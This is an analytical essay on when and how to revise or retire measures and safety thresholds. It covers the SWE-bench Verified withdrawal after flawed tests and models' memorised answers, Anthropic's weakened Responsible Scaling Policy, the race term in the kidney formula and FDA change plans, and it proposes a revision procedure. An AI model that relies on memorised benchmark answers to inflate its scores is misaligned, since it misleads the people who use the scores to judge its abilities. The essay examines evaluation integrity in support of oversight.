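- Scores rise but results in real use don't.
- Test material turns up in training data.

Some of these signs can have harmless causes. For example, scores may bunch together because the leading models really are about equally good. The signs are therefore reason enough to investigate a test, but not to withdraw it. A gap between scores and real use would be the strongest evidence of a problem, but it is also the hardest sign to see. Gasser and colleagues cite a March 2026 report by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology that found that monitoring of systems in use is much less developed than testing before release.

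They also want regulators to use a separate measure for each aspect of a system, instead of one combined score. Hiring software might get separate scores for accuracy, equal selection rates across groups, and stability across different sets of applicants. This stops a good result in one area from hiding a bad one in another, but the regulator then needs a rule for conflicting results. If a model has to pass ten independent tests that each wrongly fail safe models 5% of the time, a safe model has about a 40% chance of failing at least one. If passing any one test is enough, the company can pick the easiest.

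Finally, every major test would have a *sunset clause*, making it invalid on a set date unless someone revalidates it. Gasser and colleagues justify this by claiming that "all metrics decay under sufficient optimization pressure". This claim is almost impossible to refute, because if a measure survives, anyone can say it hasn't yet faced sufficient pressure.

Two of their own examples fit it badly. In 2015 US regulators learned that Volkswagen had installed software that recognised a laboratory emissions test and cut the car's pollution during it. The chemical measurement of the exhaust was sound, but the mistake was to measure only in the laboratory. Tests on the road exposed the higher emissions. The Hubble Space Telescope went into orbit in 1990 with a misshapen mirror because NASA's contractor had checked its shape with a badly calibrated instrument. That instrument was wrong from the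 start, and nobody had been trying to cheat it.

Goodhart's law applies mainly where people have an easy way to change the score without changing what it measures, such as training a model on the answers. In the Gujarat experiment, a factory whose auditor no longer depended on it could do little to improve its readings except pollute less, and pollution fell. Regular review is worthwhile even if only some measures fail, as long as nobody can tell beforehand which ones.

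### SWE-bench Verified

The withdrawal of SWE-bench Verified is one of the best documented for any AI test. OpenAI released this set of 500 programming problems in August 2024. Each problem comes from a real bug report in an open-source project, and the model writes a fix without seeing the tests that decide whether the fix passes. To build the set, engineers reviewed 1,699 problems from an older benchmark, with three people checking each one. Companies soon reported scores on it whenever they released a leading model.

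Progress then slowed, and the best score rose only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes how the company investigated whether the models or the test caused the slowdown. At least six engineers reviewed each of the 138 problems that OpenAI's o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts.

| Finding | Problems | Share of the 138 |
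|---|---|---|
| Tests demand details that the problem never mentions, such as a particular function name | 49 | 35.5% |
| Tests check for extra features that the problem doesn't ask for | 26 | 18.8% |
| Other serious flaws | 7 | 5.1% |
| No serious flaw found | 56 | 40.6% |

The 82 flawed problems make up 16.4% of the test. If none of them can be solved without inside knowledge, a model without that knowledge could score at most 83.6%, less than three points above the record. Yet OpenAI's GPT-5.2 had solved 31 problems that the company considered almost impossible. Those 31 are worth 6.2 points, slightly more than the record had risen in the previous six months. In one case the model cited, in its written reasoning, a software parameter that wasn't in the problem and the later release that introduced it.

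OpenAI then used GPT-5 to question three other models, GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash, about the problems. All three could reproduce the original fix or the exact wording of some problems, and Gemini did so for one problem when given only its identification number. On 23 February 2026 OpenAI announced that it had stopped reporting scores on the test and advised other developers to do the same.

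Only the memorised answers are the kind of decay Gasser and colleagues describe. The faulty tests had been there since 2024 and had each got past three reviewers. They mattered less while models failed most problems through their own mistakes, but accounted for more of the remaining failures as models improved. A review triggered by scores may therefore work better than one scheduled by date. If OpenAI had promised to re-examine the failures once a model passed 70%, it would have found the flaws earlier.

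The audit covered only problems that o3 often failed, so it provides little evidence about tests that accept wrong solutions. The 59.4% rate of flaws also doesn't apply to the other 362 problems. OpenAI had an interest in the outcome, because Anthropic held the record at the time. But OpenAI published specific problems and transcripts that its rivals could check, and Epoch AI now labels the benchmark "Flawed" on its *SWE-bench Verified* page.

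Nobody had the power to withdraw the test for everyone. OpenAI recommended a successor, SWE-bench Pro, on which it found rarer and milder signs of memorisation, but other companies could keep quoting the old scores. Epoch AI also notes that it made major upgrades that month to its scaffold, the software through which a model works on the problems. Such upgrades can raise a score even if the model hasn't changed, so a score is hard to interpret unless the software version is reported along with the test.

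### Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy 3.0

OpenAI gained no new freedom by dropping a benchmark, because a benchmark doesn't limit what the company may do. A safety policy, however, is meant to restrain the company that writes it. Anthropic called its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) "a public commitment" not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophe unless safeguards kept the risk acceptable. It removed that language in Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026. GovAI compared the two versions in detail.

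| | Before | Under version 3.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Pausing | Anthropic would pause if it lacked the required safeguards, with an exception if rivals went ahead without equivalent ones | No promise to pause |
| Protection against theft by states | A future requirement for Anthropic | A recommendation for the whole industry |
| First threshold for AI research | A model that can do an entry-level researcher's job | Removed |
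| Existing weapons safeguards | Required | Still required |
| Risk assessment | Mostly in documents about single models | A report every three to six months that also covers some internal models |

Anthropic gave three reasons. First, its thresholds were ambiguous. Models passed most of the quick biology tests, so Anthropic could not make a strong claim that the risk was low, but the tests didn't show that it was high either. Laboratory trials took so long that more powerful models were available by the time the trials finished. Second, the political climate had turned against regulation. Third, no single company could put the strongest safeguards in place, since the research organisation RAND had judged the highest level of security "currently not possible".

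Under Anthropic's old policy, a finding that a model had crossed one of the higher thresholds could have forced the company to stop development unilaterally. Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, says in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026) that he felt "an enormous amount of pressure" to declare that models lacked the relevant abilities, though he doesn't think the company made unreasonable decisions. This pressure is a serious objection to any threshold with drastic consequences. Anthropic responded by softening the consequences. It could instead have let someone with no stake in the answer decide whether a model had crossed the threshold, but it kept that decision inside the company.

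Critics objected less to the new policy than to how Anthropic had described the old one. Oliver Habryka wrote in the comments on Karnofsky's post that Anthropic employees had told him more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company. In his view, a promise that its maker can change at any time isn't a commitment. Another commenter said that people had expected the safeguards to be adjusted but the "if-then" structure to stay, and had made career decisions on that basis. Karnofsky replied that he had always expected drastic revisions, and had seen few specifics about who promised what.

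In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026), Mowshowitz quotes an exchange about when Anthropic would pause. A critic complained that the policy didn't make this clear, and Evan Hubinger, an Anthropic researcher, answered that the conditions were "very clear" and suggested that the critic hadn't read it. Hubinger later explained that he had meant only that the text stated the conditions, not that they would never change. Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic was right to admit that it wouldn't keep its promises but should still lose trust for having made them. GovAI's reviewers also prefer honesty to commitments that a company won't follow, though they worry that other companies will copy the weaker promises without the extra reporting.

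This revision partly reflected what was learned about the measure and partly loosened the commitment, and the reasons for each change help to tell the two apart. The discovery that biology tests couldn't settle the question is evidence about the measure. Competition and politics make the promise harder to keep, which may justify dropping it, but they don't show that the threshold was in the wrong place.

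The timing of a change can also suggest why it was made. On 10 February Anthropic announced its finding that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the entry-level researcher threshold. Two weeks later it removed the threshold. Crossing it would have required Anthropic to make a written case that it had reduced the risk from misaligned models. The company had already begun to publish similar reports voluntarily, so the practical loss was small. But it could have removed all doubt about its reasons by continuing to report where its models stood on the old threshold. An earlier change raises the same doubt. In May 2025, eight days before releasing the first model under its stronger security standard, Anthropic removed sophisticated insiders from the threats that standard had to cover. It argued that very few employees could steal a model. That may be right, but outsiders can't tell whether this argument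 or the coming release led to the change.

A company may still meet a threshold after narrowing its definition. According to Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), the company changed its remaining AI research threshold again in July. Under the new wording, a model doesn't cross the threshold if AI's contribution only offsets a slowdown from other causes. This made the threshold harder to meet, but the company told investors in November that it had met it.

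Mowshowitz promised in April to publicly admit he was wrong if Anthropic ever paused for a long time and the pause did the company real harm. On 30 November, Anthropic announced a pause on general releases of new advanced models, but it is too early to tell whether this pause will meet those conditions. It does show that a company can pause without having promised to. Customers and rivals still can't count on the pause to last, because Anthropic is free to end it at any time.

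### The race term in the kidney formula

Doctors use a patient's age, sex and blood level of creatinine, a waste product, to estimate how fast the kidneys filter blood. For two decades, the standard American formulas also raised the estimate for Black patients, by 15.9% in the 2009 version, because Black participants in the original studies had higher creatinine levels than other participants with the same kidney function.

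This mattered most near a threshold. SRTR (2024), the national registry of transplant recipients, explains that the formula affected when patients could join the waiting list, which has a cut-off of 20 millilitres a minute. A Black patient whose result was 18 without the race term got 20.9 with it, and so could not start gaining waiting time until the disease got worse.

The National Kidney Foundation and the American Society of Nephrology set up a joint task force that included patients. Over ten months it considered 26 ways of estimating kidney function. Its final report, announced in September 2021, drew on comments from hundreds of patients and relatives. The report recommended a new formula that does not include race, and wider use of a second blood marker, cystatin C, to confirm results (American Society of Nephrology, 2021).

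Accuracy alone couldn't have decided the matter. Lesley Inker and colleagues, who developed the new formula, compared it with the old one on the same people in 2021. These are the typical errors they found, in millilitres a minute:

| | Black patients | Other patients |
|---|---|---|
| Old formula | 3.7 too high | 0.5 too high |
| New formula | 3.6 too low | 3.9 too high |

The new formula is about as far off for Black patients as the old one, but in the opposite direction, and it is less accurate for everyone else. Near the transplant cut-off, an estimate that is too low gives a patient earlier access, while one that is too high delays it. Which error is worse is a value judgement, and that is a good reason for the task force to have included patients.

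From July 2022, the Organ Procurement and Transplantation Network (OPTN), which runs the national waiting list, barred kidney-function formulas that include race. This helped new patients but did not restore the waiting time others had already lost. OPTN's *Modify Waiting Time for Candidates Affected by Race-Inclusive Estimated Glomerular Filtration Rate* records that the OPTN board unanimously approved a correction in December 2022. Hospitals had to find the Black candidates on their lists whom the old formula had delayed, and apply to backdate their waiting time. A kidney recipient, Precious McCowan, sat on the committee behind the change, according to UNOS's *Waiting time adjustment approved for kidney transplant candidates affected by race-based calculation*.

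By June 2025, 21,119 kidney transplant candidates had received credit for a median of 1.7 extra years of waiting time under the wait-time modification policy. HealthDay's *Wait-Time Modification Policy Tied to Increase in Kidney Transplants in Black Individuals* reports a study by Rohan Khazanchi and colleagues that associated the policy with 5.3 more transplants per 1,000 listings among Black candidates. Epocrates' *Race-neutral kidney function policy boosts transplant access for Black patients* (2026) describes the increase as short-term. The study wasn't a randomised experiment, so other changes could account for part of the increase.

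OPTN had chosen in advance what to monitor, including deaths on the waiting list and time from listing to transplant, with reviews after about six months, one year and two years (OPTN, 2024). The first review found that deaths among Black candidates had fallen from 4.99 to 4.42 per 100 patient-years. But OPTN cautioned that deaths had fallen in every other group too, so the policy might not be the cause. UNOS was less careful and said in the full headline of *New monitoring data shows kidney policies aimed at reducing health disparities* that the policies were working.

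*A Single-Center Assessment of the Race Neutral eGFR Calculation* followed 274 eligible patients at one hospital, of whom only 109 received extra time. Another 104 missed out because the hospital didn't have their old laboratory results, and nine had died. AI developers could avoid the problem of missing records by keeping the transcripts behind every important score. If a scoring rule proves wrong, someone can then re-mark the old answers and find out which past decisions it affected.

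### Agreeing changes in advance

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) can approve some changes to an AI-based medical device in advance. In a *predetermined change control plan*, the device's maker describes the changes it expects to make, how it will test them and what risks they might bring. If the FDA approves the plan along with the device, the maker can make those changes later without a new application. These plans are optional, although Gasser and colleagues write that the FDA requires them. Congress authorised the plans in December 2022, and the FDA's guidance for AI software, first finalised two years later, only makes recommendations.

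For example, the maker of software that looks for tumours in lung scans might plan to retrain it for new scanners. The plan could state that the new version must find at least as many tumours as the old one in a fixed set of scans, with no more false alarms. If the new version falls short, the maker keeps the old one. Using the software on children would be outside the plan and need a new application.

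A plan like this keeps the test the same while the product changes. To revise an AI risk measure, an institute would instead run the new test on a fixed set of models whose results on the old test it already knows.

### A procedure for revision

The table combines these precedents into one procedure and illustrates it with an imaginary test for deciding whether a model needs stronger safeguards against weapons misuse. The numbers are only examples.

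| Step | How it might work | Tried or only proposed? |
|---|---|---|
| Fix the triggers beforehand | Review the test every year, and whenever a model scores 80% or does 10 points better on published questions than on hidden ones | OPTN fixed its measures and review dates. Triggers based on AI scores are a proposal. |
| Number the versions | Each score names the version of the questions, marking rules and software | Tried: Anthropic numbers its policies, and METR its time-horizon tasks |
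| Run old and new together | Give both tests to the same 20 models and publish every result | Tried with the kidney formulas; only proposed here for AI safety thresholds |
| Publish the reasons | State what evidence prompted the change and who would benefit | Anthropic and OpenAI have published reasons |
| Make loosening harder than tightening | Require outside approval to loosen, but let the company tighten at once | Anthropic says it will try not to lower its safety goals merely because it can't meet them. Outside approval is a proposal. |
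| Let outsiders ask for a review | Anyone with relevant evidence can ask, and must get an answer within 90 days | Anthropic clarified its policy after readers' comments but had no duty to. A right to an answer is a proposal. |
| Set a default | Decide beforehand what happens if nobody acts | Common in legislation; a proposal for AI tests |

When the old and new tests run together, the overall rate of agreement can mislead. Suppose the old test flags eight of 20 models, and the new one flags six of those eight and no others. The tests agree on 90% of the models, but both disagreements favour the company, because the new test passes two models that the old one flagged. Reviewers should examine those two models closely before they retire the old test.

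The stricter rule for loosening follows from how much harm each of the two mistakes does. Someone who thinks a missed danger is 19 times as bad as a false alarm should drop an effective safeguard only when the chance that it is needed falls below 5%. Karnofsky's warning still applies, because staff who consider a rule unreasonable may follow its letter and ignore its purpose. Outside approval therefore needs a deadline, so that a company with good evidence can get rid of a useless rule. Sometimes it is also unclear which change counts as loosening. Removing the race term made it easier to join the transplant list, but a lower estimate of kidney function can also prevent a patient from taking some drugs or donating a kidney. In such cases, it makes sense to apply the stricter rule to any change that benefits whoever proposes it.

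The default matters most when one side gains from delay. If a duty expires along with its test, a company can escape the duty by preventing agreement on a replacement test. The US ban on assault weapons lapsed in 2004 because Congress didn't renew it. A safer sunset clause would end the test but keep the duty. The company would have to treat its model as over the threshold until a valid test was ready, which would give it a reason to help build one quickly. This would be unfair where the regulator causes the delay. For those cases, a legislature could write a fallback figure into the law that takes effect unless the regulator publishes reasons for choosing another.
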